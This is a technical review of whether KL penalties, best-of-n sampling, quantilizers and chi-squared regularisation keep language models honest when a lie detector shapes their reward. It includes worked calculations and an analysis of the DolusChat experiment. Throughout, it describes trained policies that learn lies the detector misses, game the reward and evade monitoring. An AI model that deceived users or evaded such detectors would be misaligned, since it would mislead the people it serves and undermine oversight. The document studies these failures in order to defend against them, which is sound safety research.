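Both versions need a reliable agreement detector. They also apply only to prompts where the user is wrong, so a developer has to recognise those prompts too. Otherwise the penalty would discourage agreement with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues expect answers that endorse a view through selective framing to be difficult to detect, because they resemble neutral ones. Their proof does not cover cases where the detector misses some of them.

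### A worked example with an imperfect detector

A small calculation with invented starting shares can fill that gap. Suppose the reference model answers honestly 90% of the time and deceptively 10% of the time, and the detector has a TPR of 90%. Then 9% of responses are lies that the detector flags and 1% are lies that it misses. The rewards are again those of Cundy and Gleave: 1 for honest answers, −1 for flagged lies and 2 for unflagged ones.

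Multiplying each share by e^(R/β) and rescaling gives the optimal policy. At β = 0.2, for example, the weights are 0.9·e⁵ ≈ 134 for honesty, 0.09·e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0006 for flagged lies and 0.01·e¹⁰ ≈ 220 for undetected lies, so undetected lies make up 62% of responses. The last column repeats the calculation for a detector with a TPR of 99%, which misses a tenth as many lies.

| β | Honest | Flagged lies | Undetected lies | Undetected lies at 99% TPR |
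|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 95.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 92.3% | 0.2% | 7.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 38% | under 0.001% | 62% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | under 0.001% | 99.6% | 96% |

With the 90% detector, the penalty at first reduces total deception, from 10% to a minimum of 4.2% at a β of about 1.04. At that point, two thirds of the remaining lies are undetected, and the average reward for a lie equals the reward for an honest answer. Any further optimisation increases deception, which exceeds its original 10% when β drops below 0.44. The share of flagged responses falls throughout, even while total deception rises.

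Under weak optimisation, a behaviour that the reference model almost never shows is barely amplified, because the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this effectively eliminates amplification, but the example shows that their conclusion fails under strong optimisation. The other factor, (E₁ − E₀)/Z, can grow to nearly 1/p, so a behaviour that starts at 1% can still take over almost completely.

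A larger penalty weight would barely help. At λ = 3, total deception exceeds its original level below β = 0.436. If λ were infinite and flagged lies disappeared altogether, the threshold would be 0.434. Undetected lies only have to become ten times as common relative to honest answers to replace all the lies that the detector caught. In general, if an undetected lie earns G points more than the truth, no λ can keep deception at its original level once β falls below

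G / log( 1/(1 − TPR) )

With a perfect detector, λ = 1 would be enough at every β, because every lie earns one point more than the truth before the penalty.

A better detector helps less than one might expect. Undetected lies become as common as honest answers when

β = G / log( honest share / undetected share )

where the shares are those of the reference model. For the 90% detector this is 1/log 90, or 0.22. For the 99% detector it is 1/log 900, or 0.15. In this model, then, a tenfold reduction in missed lies lets the developer lower β by only a third, because the detector's miss rate enters through a logarithm. The reward gap G enters directly. If an undetected lie earned 1.5 instead of 2, the crossover would fall to 0.11 even with the 90% detector. To get the same result by improving the detector, the developer would need one that missed about one lie in 900. Reducing what a successful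 lie earns, for instance by having better-informed raters, may therefore be worth more than improving the detector, at least when the limit on optimisation is a KL penalty.

Honest answers never vanish entirely in this model, and there is no sharp threshold. The log-odds of an undetected lie against the truth rise linearly with 1/β, although the share of undetected lies climbs steeply as β falls from 0.5 to 0.2. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) also finds, in a mathematical model of training against a noisy verifier, that any β above zero prevents complete collapse into bad responses, but that the policy can come arbitrarily close as β shrinks.

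### The same example under best-of-n

Best-of-n selects an undetected lie whenever at least one of the n samples is one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ for the 90% detector and 1 − 0.999ⁿ for the 99% detector. (Theorem 3 assumes that no two samples tie for the highest reward, and here ties are common, so it is simpler to calculate the result directly.)

| n | Undetected lies at 90% TPR | Undetected lies at 99% TPR |
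|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 47% | 6.2% |
| 256 | 92% | 23% |

Total deception again falls and then rises. It is lowest at n = 2 (2.8%) and exceeds the reference model's 10% from n = 11 onwards.

The better detector helps much more with best-of-n than the change in β suggested. Undetected lies reach half of all responses at about 69 samples with the 90% detector and about 693 with the 99% detector, because the 99% detector misses a tenth as many lies. Each sample takes computation, so a developer who uses best-of-n might well stop before the problem becomes serious, whereas lowering β from 0.22 to 0.15 takes very little extra computation.

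Reducing the reward for an undetected lie has no effect under best-of-n unless it falls to the reward for the truth. If the truth earns 1, an undetected lie that earns 1.01 wins just as often as one that earns 2.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The most important assumption is that every lie the detector misses earns a reward of 2 and every lie it catches earns −1. This is guaranteed when the detector's score is part of the reward, but not when a reward model has to learn the difference from labels. In one variant of their experiment, Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model to sort responses into categories. It recognised almost all lies as lies, but with a detector TPR of 88% it identified only about 35% of the undetected lies as undetected.

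Suppose the same happened in the example, and the other 65% of undetected lies earned −1. At β = 0.2 the undetected share would be 37% instead of 62%, and the crossover would move from 0.22 to 0.18. A reward model that could not tell the two kinds of lie apart would protect even better. If it gave every lie their average reward of −0.7, lying would become rarer at every β. A crude reward model can therefore make a penalty more robust, because the policy cannot exploit a difference between lies if the reward model scores them the same.

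The example also assumes that undetected deception earns more reward than honesty. If the two earned the same, undetected lies would never exceed 1.1% of responses, since they would gain only their proportional part of the share that flagged lies lost. But equal average reward is not quite enough for safety, because optimisation favours the lies with the highest rewards. Suppose every honest answer earned exactly 1, while rewards for undetected lies followed a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Undetected lies would still become as common as honest answers at a β of about 0.17.

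The example also simplifies the detector in two ways. Honest answers keep their reward of 1 even if the detector flags them by mistake, and the detector misses the same responses before and after training. In practice, a policy might find kinds of lie that the reference model almost never produced. An exact optimum can only reweight responses that already have some probability under the reference model, so the 1% in the example has to include all such lies, however unlikely each one is.

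### Where real training departs from the optimum

Real training also moves a network's shared parameters in small steps, and the result can differ from the formula in either direction. Li and colleagues measured this by training a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems, a task small enough to calculate every probability. Their verifier accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each problem. Both earned the same reward, so the exact optimum would have left the wrong answer's share of accepted responses unchanged, at about 13%.

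When each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem, that share fell to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, with runs ranging from 2% to 56%. Under GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to each prompt, the wrong answer that worked everywhere gained about 66 percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute this to the problems sharing parameters, so that accepting an answer on one problem makes it more likely on others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. The pattern disappeared when they gave each problem its own copy of the network.

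By analogy, a blind spot that works on many prompts might spread faster than the worked example suggests, and one that works on a single prompt might die out, though Li and colleagues used neither a language model nor a learned detector. The KL penalty also had a drawback in their results. With wrong answers that each worked on one problem, a β of 0.3 pulled the policy back to the reference model's mix of right and wrong answers, as the formula predicts. This undid the improvement that training would have made, leaving accuracy at 82% instead of 98%.

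Evidence from language-model training is consistent with the view that the result of training depends on more than the optimum. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. Doing this k times applies the weight e^(R/β) k times, so the exact optimum is the same as for one run at β/k. The two procedures reached similar proxy rewards, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements, which the optimum alone cannot explain.

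At low β, a trained policy may depart from the exact solution in the other direction. In the exact solution, undetected lies with equal rewards keep their relative proportions, so the policy stays as varied within that group as the reference model was. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a real network, which usually cannot represent the exact solution, will instead collapse towards a few high-reward outputs as β shrinks. If those outputs were lies that the detector missed, the policy would keep repeating them, which might make them easier for a human reviewer to spot.

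## What does a limit on divergence guarantee, and when does the guarantee fail?

Real training can miss the exact optimum in either direction, so a developer wants a guarantee that holds for any policy, however training arrived at it. Best-of-n sampling and a cap on KL divergence both provide one by limiting how common a set of responses can become, given how common it was in the reference model. The set could be all undetected lies, including kinds nobody has thought of.

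### Two bounds

Let q be the probability that a response from the reference model belongs to the set. For any set and any reward, best-of-n returns a response from the set with probability at most 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The previous section's example reached this limit because undetected lies earned the highest reward. The limit is itself at most n·q, which is 16% for best-of-16 at q = 1%.

For a trained policy, let s be the set's final probability and K the policy's divergence from the reference model. Then

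s·log(s/q) + (1 − s)·log((1 − s)/(1 − q)) ≤ K

The left side is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability s and the other with probability q. Recording only whether a response is in the set discards information, which can never increase a KL divergence. The divergence between the full distributions is therefore at least as large as the divergence between the coins.

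For q = 1%, under the inequality, s can reach about 10% at K = 0.15 nats, about 36% at 1 nat, and 100% at 4.6 nats, which is log(1/q). K is the divergence for a whole response, summed over its tokens, so a 200-token answer that diverges by 0.01 nats per token has a K of 2 nats.

A better detector affects the two bounds very differently. The table shows this for two limits that are about equally strict at q = 1%.

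| Undetected lies in the reference model (q) | Most that best-of-10 allows | Most that K = 0.15 allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% |

Best-of-n gives a stronger guarantee than a KL limit because it can't make any response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference model. A KL limit caps only the average logarithm of the change in likelihood, so a policy can make a few very rare responses vastly more likely. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats from the reference model, but another policy at that distance could produce undetected lies 55% of the time.

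To use either bound, the developer has to estimate q. If reviewers who know the facts check 300 responses from the reference model and find no undetected lies, q is below 1% with 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that best-of-16 returns undetected lies less than 1% of the time, the reviewers would have to check about 4,800 responses and find none. They can do this before optimisation starts, when nothing has yet selected for lies that fool people.

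### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) built a decision rule around such a cap. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction f. No action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as before, so the expected cost is at most 1/f times that of the base distribution, or ten times for the top 10% of actions. This holds even for costs the designer left out of the utility function. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way.

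Best-of-n has the same limit on expected harm as a quantilizer with f = 1/n, but the responses it picks rank slightly lower by reward. A random choice from the top sixteenth of responses is at the 97th percentile on average, and best-of-16 is at the 94th. A developer could come close to the quantilizer by drawing 160 responses and choosing at random among the ten with the highest rewards. This takes ten times the computation and gives no more protection against undetected lies. If they make up 1% of responses and earn the highest reward, the quantilizer picks one 16% of the time and best-of-16 picks one 15% of the time.

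The cap applies to each reply, so the limit on a whole conversation is looser. If a manipulation takes three particular replies in a row, best-of-16 at every turn could make that sequence up to 16³ = 4,096 times as likely as sampling one reply per turn would. MIRI lists repeated games, which raise a similar problem, among the situations that quantilizers handle badly.

### An average budget can hide concentrated change

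A KL limit usually applies to the average divergence over all prompts, as in the optimisation problem that Aouad and colleagues study. On a prompt where q is 1%, replacing every response with an undetected lie takes 4.6 nats. An average of 0.15 nats therefore allows complete replacement on about 3% of prompts if the policy stays the same on the rest. Undetected lies would then make up about 4% of all responses, within the 10% that the bound allows, but people who sent those prompts would receive only undetected lies.

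Optimisation also tends to concentrate change on certain prompts. With one β for all prompts, the exact optimum moves furthest where the reward gaps are largest. If a few users reward flattery far more than others do, the policy will change most for them. Williams and colleagues found models that singled out a minority of users. Best-of-n doesn't allow this concentration, because the developer draws n samples for every prompt and the bound holds for each prompt. A developer who uses a KL penalty could get some warning by logging the divergence for each prompt.

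KL divergence also does not measure what a change means. Gao and colleagues warn that tiny but well-targeted changes could substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget, while other changes add divergence without affecting the proxy or the gold reward. Suppose that a reference model asked whether a product has a known fault answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A policy that always falsely answers "no" is only 1.2 nats away from the reference model, while one that opens every reply with a harmless greeting the reference model uses 1% of the time is 4.6 nats away.

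### When the reference model already deceives

Both bounds depend on q, the reference model's rate of undetected lies, so they are weak if that model already deceives people. If q is 10%, a KL limit of 0.15 nats allows the rate to rise to 30%, and best-of-16 allows it to rise to 81%.

The KL inequality also sets a minimum on how often the policy deceives. If the reference model deceives in half of its answers to some type of question, any policy within 0.15 nats of it on those questions must still deceive in at least 23% of its answers. Eliminating deception takes log(1/(1 − q)) nats, where q is the reference model's deception rate. That is 0.69 nats for a model that deceives half the time and 2.3 for one that deceives 90% of the time. A tight limit can therefore prevent training from eliminating deception even when the detector is perfect.

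Quantilizers depend on a similar assumption about the base distribution. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that a teacher writing a reward function may leave out some possible failures, but not mistakes they often make themselves. An anti-manipulation penalty could easily violate this assumption. Selective framing and mild flattery are common in human writing, so a reference model trained on that writing may produce them often, and they are among the hardest things for a detector to catch.

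### Rare responses with enormous rewards

The bounds limit how often a policy deceives, but they don't ensure that optimisation improves the policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, under some conditions, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward and stay arbitrarily close to the reference model, yet be no more useful than the reference model.

The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly larger errors become less likely. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, as in a power law. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as a normal distribution is.

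The proof constructs a policy that almost always copies the reference model. It picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of responses that score above t to 1/t. If the average score was zero before, it is now about 1 or more, because the policy earns at least t about once in t responses. The divergence is roughly

(1/t)·log( (1/t) / P(score > t) )

Suppose the scores follow a power law with P(score > t) = 1/t³, and the policy raises the probability of a score above t to 1/t. At t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand, and the KL divergence is about 0.013 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the gain in average reward is at least as large, but the divergence falls to about 0.00003 nats. With an exponential tail, P(score > t) = e^(−t), the divergence is 0.99 nats at t = 1,000 and stays close to 1 at higher thresholds. The policy can get a larger gain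 by raising the probability to a fixed multiple of 1/t, and under a heavy tail the divergence still shrinks towards zero as t grows.

If V is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can improve V only slightly. So when only the error is heavy-tailed, almost all of the policy's enormous reward comes from the error.

This is compatible with the bound on s. When the divergence is close to zero, undetected lies are about as rare as in the reference model, so the optimisation was wasted but did not make the policy generally deceptive. But the bound limits only how often such lies occur, and a very rare response could still do a lot of harm.

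The policy in the proof is one of many with a high score, and Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would find it. They think that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, possibly along with utility. They are more pessimistic about holding divergence at a fixed value, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did in their lie-detector experiments. A policy already at that value can still raise its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can offset the added divergence by letting the quality of its ordinary responses fall. This argument is informal and applies only if the error has a heavy tail.

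The problem can also arise in methods that don't use KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues considered a selector that accepts any response scoring above a threshold, and found that if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, average utility returns to its original level as the threshold rises.

### When KL regularisation does work

If the error X is independent of the true utility V, both have light tails, and V has no upper limit, then average true utility grows without limit as β falls. This happens because the exact solution's weight, e^(U/β), equals e^(V/β)·e^(X/β). When X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every level of V and cancels out, so the policy improves V as if the proxy contained no error.

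Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues show that it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of utility. In their example, V has a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The very highest scores then come from mediocre responses, because only those have large errors. As the threshold rises, average utility levels off at 1 instead of growing. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the range, responses with V close to 1 need the least help from the error.)

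Errors in an anti-manipulation penalty depend on utility, because the penalised reward is too high for lies that the detector misses. In the previous section's worked example, no reward exceeded 2, so there was no heavy tail, yet undetected lies still took over at low β. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and utility also explains why the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

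Researchers tested two real reward models for heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward, which is very little for that much divergence.

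These results are reassuring about heavy tails, but they cover only two fairly small models, and the search could reach only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also don't strictly prove that the error is light-tailed, though exceptions are unusual.

None of the tests included a penalty. If the detector's score lies between 0 and 1, subtracting λ times that score changes the reward by at most λ and can't create a heavy tail. An unbounded score, like the one Papadatos and Freedman used, could in principle create one. Capping the score would remove that risk but might also remove useful information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with capped rewards, which has no incentive to avoid huge losses. Similarly, a capped penalty is the same for a lie that ruins someone's life as for any other lie that reaches the cap.

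### Chi-squared divergence

KL divergence grows slowly when a policy makes a rare response much more common, so several researchers have proposed chi-squared divergence instead:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of π(y)/π_ref(y), minus 1

KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a response that becomes a thousand times as likely enters the KL average as 6.9 and the χ² average as 1,000. In the power-law example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats at t = 1,000 has a χ² of about 1,000, and its χ² grows as the threshold rises.

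Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a guarantee from this. They call a reward a good proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the reference model's responses. If ρ is the correlation, which must be positive, then for every policy that produces only responses the reference model could produce,

(true gain)/σ_V ≥ (1/ρ)·[ (proxy gain)/σ_R − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) ]

where σ_V and σ_R are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards over those responses. After scaling both rewards to a standard deviation of 1, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain has variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the average of that part by at most √((1 − ρ²)·χ²). Any proxy gain beyond this amount must come with a true gain.

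A developer can maximise the right-hand side by maximising the proxy reward minus c·√χ², where c = σ_R·√(1 − ρ²). Unlike β in ordinary training, c comes from quantities the developer can estimate before training.

### What chi-squared would add to a penalty

A limit on χ² also restricts undetected lies directly, since s can be at most q + √(χ²·q(1 − q)). At q = 1%, a χ² limit of 0.82 allows s to reach 10%, as does the KL limit of 0.15 nats. But at q = 0.1% the χ² limit allows 3% and the KL limit 5%, and at q = 0.01% they allow 0.9% and 3%. Lowering q with a better detector therefore reduces the maximum s more than it does under a KL limit, though less than under best-of-n.

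In the previous section's worked example, every lie earned more than every honest answer before the penalty, so the reward had a correlation of −1 with honesty and the theorem did not apply. With the penalty and the 90% detector, the correlation is 0.87, so the guarantee would apply, with c at about 0.28. The policy that maximises the resulting objective produces no flagged lies and 2.3% undetected ones, down from 10% deception in the reference model. With KL regularisation, the lowest total deception was 4.2%, reached at only one value of β.

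Chi-squared regularisation works well when the developer knows how often the detector fails, but it doesn't provide that information, so the developer has to measure the correlation with labels that don't come from the detector. If they assumed that every unflagged response was honest, they would get a correlation of 0.985 and a c of about 0.10, and the best policy under that objective consists entirely of undetected lies.

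The evidence from language models is modest. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model, with no penalty for deception, and used a larger reward model as the true reward. The reference model's true reward was 16.37, and training without regularisation reduced it to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each method, the median over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for χ². That difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), although the χ² runs varied much less (0.07). They also found that χ² worked over a wider range of coefficients, which matters more in practice because a developer cannot use the true reward to choose the best coefficient.

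Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may be useless for some proxies. They construct cases in which a better policy exists but the right-hand side never rises above zero, so a cautious developer would stay with the reference model. In parallel, Huang and colleagues (2024) propose χ² for a DPO-like method, in work that is mostly theoretical. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a good proxy and uses robust optimisation, which plans for the worst case consistent with the known facts.

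For long conversations, developers also need to change what the divergence compares, whichever divergence they use. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that when actions affect later situations, no penalty on the divergence of individual actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. They recommend comparing how often each policy reaches each situation instead. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two comparisons are equivalent. But a chatbot that changes a user's beliefs a little with each reply could stay close to the reference model in every reply and still leave the user with beliefs that the reference model would rarely produce.

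## Does a stronger KL penalty keep a model honest when a lie detector shapes its reward?

The bounds in the previous section limit what any policy could do at a given divergence. To measure how trained policies behave, Cundy and Gleave let a lie detector influence the reward, trained a language model with KL penalties of different strengths, and counted its lies. When the detector caught about two thirds of lies, the policy lied almost all the time under a weak penalty and about a quarter of the time under a strong one. When it caught nine in ten, the penalty's strength mattered much less.

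### The DolusChat experiment

Cundy and Gleave needed many lies that were indisputably false, so they had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash write a dataset called DolusChat. Each of its roughly 65,000 examples gives an AI assistant a role and several pieces of background information, including something it has a motive to hide. A user then asks a question that touches on the secret, followed by one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, a glitch has made an app recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the glitch, and the deceptive one says everything has been working normally.

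They used 5% of the examples to build the detector, another 5% for the final evaluation, and the remaining 58,500 for preference training. The detector is a linear probe that takes a weighted sum of the model's middle-layer activations at the end of the response and converts it into a probability that the response is a lie. The probe caught about 68% of lies at a threshold that flagged one honest response in 1,000, and about 91% at a threshold that flagged one in 100. Catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of honest responses.

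The detector only determined who labelled each response. Cundy (2025), in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, explains why using coding work as an example. Carefully searching one coding transcript for deception could cost thousands of dollars, so a developer would want to pay for that only when something looks suspicious.

The experiment used a fixed rule in place of both the cheap and the expensive labeller. Under the rewards given earlier, an unflagged lie beat the truth 73% of the time and a flagged lie 12%, so the labels favoured honesty on average in most of the experiment. Lies won about 32% of all comparisons at a TPR of 68%, and about 17% at 91%. A reward model that recognised lies but could not distinguish flagged ones from unflagged ones would score honesty higher at any TPR above about 38%. Above that level, lying can earn more reward than honesty only if the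 reward model learns something about which lies the detector misses.

Cundy and Gleave started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it for one pass through the preferred responses and used the result as the reference model. They then used either GRPO, with eight responses to each prompt, or DPO. GRPO is on-policy, meaning the policy learns from its own responses, while DPO is off-policy here because it learns only from the pairs already in the dataset.

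GPT-4o judged whether the trained policies' responses were deceptive. It agreed with human labels 91% of the time, which is accurate enough to distinguish a policy that lies in 90% of its responses from one that lies in 25%, but not to reliably distinguish 7% from 3%.

### What happened as β changed

Cundy and Gleave trained GRPO policies with β between 0 and 0.5, with the lie detector's threshold set to a TPR of about 68%. When β was below 0.05, roughly 90% of responses were lies that the detector missed. Higher values of β reduced deception. Low values also made the responses repetitive.

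How far deception fell is less clear. The paper describes the rate as going towards zero as β increases, but *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from the researchers' organisation, FAR.AI, reports a drop from a peak of 95% to "as little as 25%". Both can be true if the rate was still falling at the highest β. For the strongest penalty, 25% is the safer figure because "towards zero" only gives the direction of change.

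It is also close to where Llama started. Before this training, the model lied in about 22% of its responses. Cundy and Gleave checked some of these by hand and found real lies, typically where the background said that outsiders were forcing the assistant to lie or where the lie was very innocuous. So with the weaker detector, a strong KL penalty mostly prevented training from making the model less honest, but there is little sign that the model became more honest.

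The inequality from the previous section gives a minimum for how far the deceptive policies had moved from the reference model. If the reference model lied 22% of the time, a policy that lies 90% of the time must be at least 1.1 nats away from it. If the reference model lied 10% of the time, the minimum is about 1.8 nats. A hard cap below these values would have made that much lying impossible, whatever the reward model had learned. A coefficient β gives no such guarantee, because the policy can move any distance if the gain in reward exceeds the added KL penalty.

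At the threshold with a TPR of about 91%, β had a much smaller effect. The developer could therefore get most of the benefit of a strong KL penalty with the same probe by lowering the threshold to flag more responses. Among the 117,000 DolusChat responses used for preference training, this would send about 13,500 more lies to the expensive labeller and only about 530 more honest responses. But half the responses in DolusChat are lies. If only one in 100 were, the same change would add about 270 lies and 1,040 honest responses, or roughly four false alarms for each extra lie caught.

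The sweep cannot show whether a high β prevents deception or only delays it. The standard GRPO run lasted 150,000 episodes, and the results compare policies at the end of training. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty on an ordinary reward worked much like early stopping, although a penalised run in their experiments did settle at a limited divergence. It would be useful to know whether the policy at β = 0.5 had settled at 25% or was still learning to lie.

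According to earlier work reported by Hollinsworth and colleagues, enough KL regularisation or a suitable penalty weight can also keep a model from evading a lie detector that is part of its reward.

### Why β mattered less with the better detector

Cundy and Gleave think that at a high TPR the reward model never learns that undetected lies are rewarded. Of the 58,500 deceptive responses in the preference data, about 18,700 go unflagged at a TPR of 68%, but only about 5,300 at 91%. Unflagged lies are preferred to the truthful response only 73% of the time, so the labels are a noisy signal of which lies the detector misses. If the reward model gives all lies low scores, a policy gains nothing by lying, and weakening the KL penalty does little harm.

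This would explain why the experiment turned out better than the worked example above, which assumes a reward model that identifies exactly which lies escape detection. In that example, undetected lies make up 99.6% of responses at β = 0.1 with a 90% detector. Cundy and Gleave ran their TPR sweep at the same β, and their policies lied less than 25% of the time when the TPR was above 80%.

They tested the explanation with the categorical reward model mentioned earlier, which had an easier task. The ordinary reward model was trained only on which response in each pair had won, while the categorical one was trained on the reward of every response to predict the probability of each possible value. GRPO then used the probability-weighted average of those values as the reward. The two reward models would agree given unlimited data, but with limited data the categorical one should learn the loophole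 sooner because its training data shows directly which lies went unflagged.

If policies stay honest because they haven't found the loophole, then those trained against the categorical model should keep lying at higher TPRs than those trained against the ordinary one. Cundy and Gleave report this result in their appendix, where policies switch from mostly deceptive to mostly honest at a TPR of about 75% with the categorical model and about 60% with the ordinary one.

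The direction of this result supports their explanation, but the size of the gap is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, policies trained against the ordinary reward model lie more than 85% of the time below a TPR of about 75%, and *Avoiding AI Deception* gives the same rate for TPRs of 60 to 70%. By those figures, the switch happens at nearly the same TPR for both reward models. A developer should therefore treat the whole range from 60 to 75% as dangerous for the ordinary reward model too.

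Cundy and Gleave also point out a gap in their explanation. As the TPR fell from 88% to 70%, the share of unflagged lies that the categorical model recognised as unflagged rose from about 35% to about 55%. Over the same range, the share of responses that were lies rose from about 25% to about 90%. They doubt that the modest change in the reward model could account for the large change in the policy.

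The way GRPO explores might be part of the answer. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy writes, and each one it reinforces makes similar ones more likely in later groups. If a policy starts out lying in 20% of its responses, then at a TPR of 88% and the recognition rates above, about 0.8% of its responses would be lies that the reward model correctly scores as unflagged. A group of eight responses would contain at least one such lie about 7% of the time. At a TPR of 70%, the figures would be 3.3% and 24%. This threefold difference in early opportunities could grow into a much larger difference by the end of training. This rough calculation treats every lie as equally likely to be unflagged, and Cundy and Gleave did not test the explanation.

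On this account, β matters most once the reward model has learned which lies escape detection and the policy has found some of them. A detector with a TPR of 91% kept this reward model from learning which lies escape. A reward model that learns more from the same data might still do so, so the results for larger models matter.

### Why DPO lied less than GRPO

The choice of algorithm made as much difference as β. Cundy and Gleave report that GRPO could produce policies that lied more than 85% of the time, while DPO policies lied less than 25% of the time at TPRs they consider realistic. *Avoiding AI Deception* adds that DPO policies lied at most 65% of the time at any TPR, and on average lied half as often as GRPO policies.

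As the detector got worse, DPO's deception rate rose gradually, roughly in line with how often lies won comparisons, while GRPO's jumped. Three policies that Cundy and Gleave examined closely, each on 100 test prompts, show the difference. The third column follows from the labelling rule.

| Policy | TPR in training | Comparisons won by lies | Responses that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
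| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |

In the first row, labellers preferred the truth in most comparisons, yet the policy almost always lied. It had learned to write the kind of lie that labellers preferred. The DPO policy, by contrast, seems to have learned little more than how often labellers prefer lies.

Cundy and Gleave attribute this to exploration. GRPO compares the rewards of eight responses to the same prompt, so it can isolate whatever makes a lie succeed. DPO trains on a single pair for each prompt, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the prompt, the wording and chance on whether a lie wins. Since both methods had the same prompts and labels, they reasonably argue that the difference must come from the algorithms. But the algorithms differ in more than exploration. For example, DPO uses no separate reward model, and their version included an extra term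 that raises the probability of the preferred responses. Training DPO on fresh responses from its own policy would show how much exploration alone contributes.

They also found that β made no significant difference to DPO, with deception staying below 10% even when β was extremely low. They contrast this with GRPO, which needed strong regularisation to stay honest. But the DPO sweep used a detector with a TPR of about 90%, and at that level GRPO didn't depend much on β either. GRPO depended strongly on β when the TPR was 68%, where they show no corresponding sweep for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO and similar methods overoptimise ordinary preference data when β is low, so it would be risky to assume that DPO needs no KL penalty with a mediocre detector.

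DPO may also be more honest partly because it is a weaker optimiser. Cundy and Gleave mention that on-policy methods consistently do better than off-policy ones such as DPO in comparisons of post-training methods, so a developer who switched to DPO might lose some of the skill that preference training is supposed to add. DolusChat cannot measure this loss, because its labels depend only on whether a response is true and whether the detector flagged it. For the same reason, the sweep shows no downside to a high β, but in ordinary training a high β would limit how much the policy could improve.

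### Signs of evasion

Cundy and Gleave found that the deceptive policies' lies evaded the detector used in training with very high probability. But the detector's scores still helped distinguish lies from truthful responses. For the GRPO policy that lied in 93% of its responses, almost all scores were below the threshold, yet many were much higher than the scores of truthful responses. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies, but it would also have flagged more truthful responses.

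This lets developers check a trained policy without new labels, by comparing all its scores with those of responses known to be honest instead of just counting flags. The scores of the GRPO policy trained at a TPR of 95% looked very similar to those of honest responses. But the check can raise false alarms. The DPO policy had clearly elevated scores even though it told the truth 85% of the time. The check could also fail if a policy learned to write lies that score like honest answers. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend monitoring with a method that wasn't used for the labelling.

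### Penalising every flagged response

Cundy and Gleave also tried a variant closer to a plain penalty, which gives every flagged response a reward of −1 without an expert check, even if the response is true. With 60,000 lies, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, this saves 48,600 expensive labels.

The variant gave similar results to the original scheme at TPRs between 50 and 90%, and policies were mostly honest between 80 and 90%. Deception increased again between 90 and 100%, and one policy trained at a TPR of 95% lied much more than the others. Cundy and Gleave suggest that false positives reveal which features the detector responds to. When the detector flags many honest responses, the reward model is trained on true answers that were penalized for features they share with lies, and it can learn those features. The policy can then avoid them without becoming honest.

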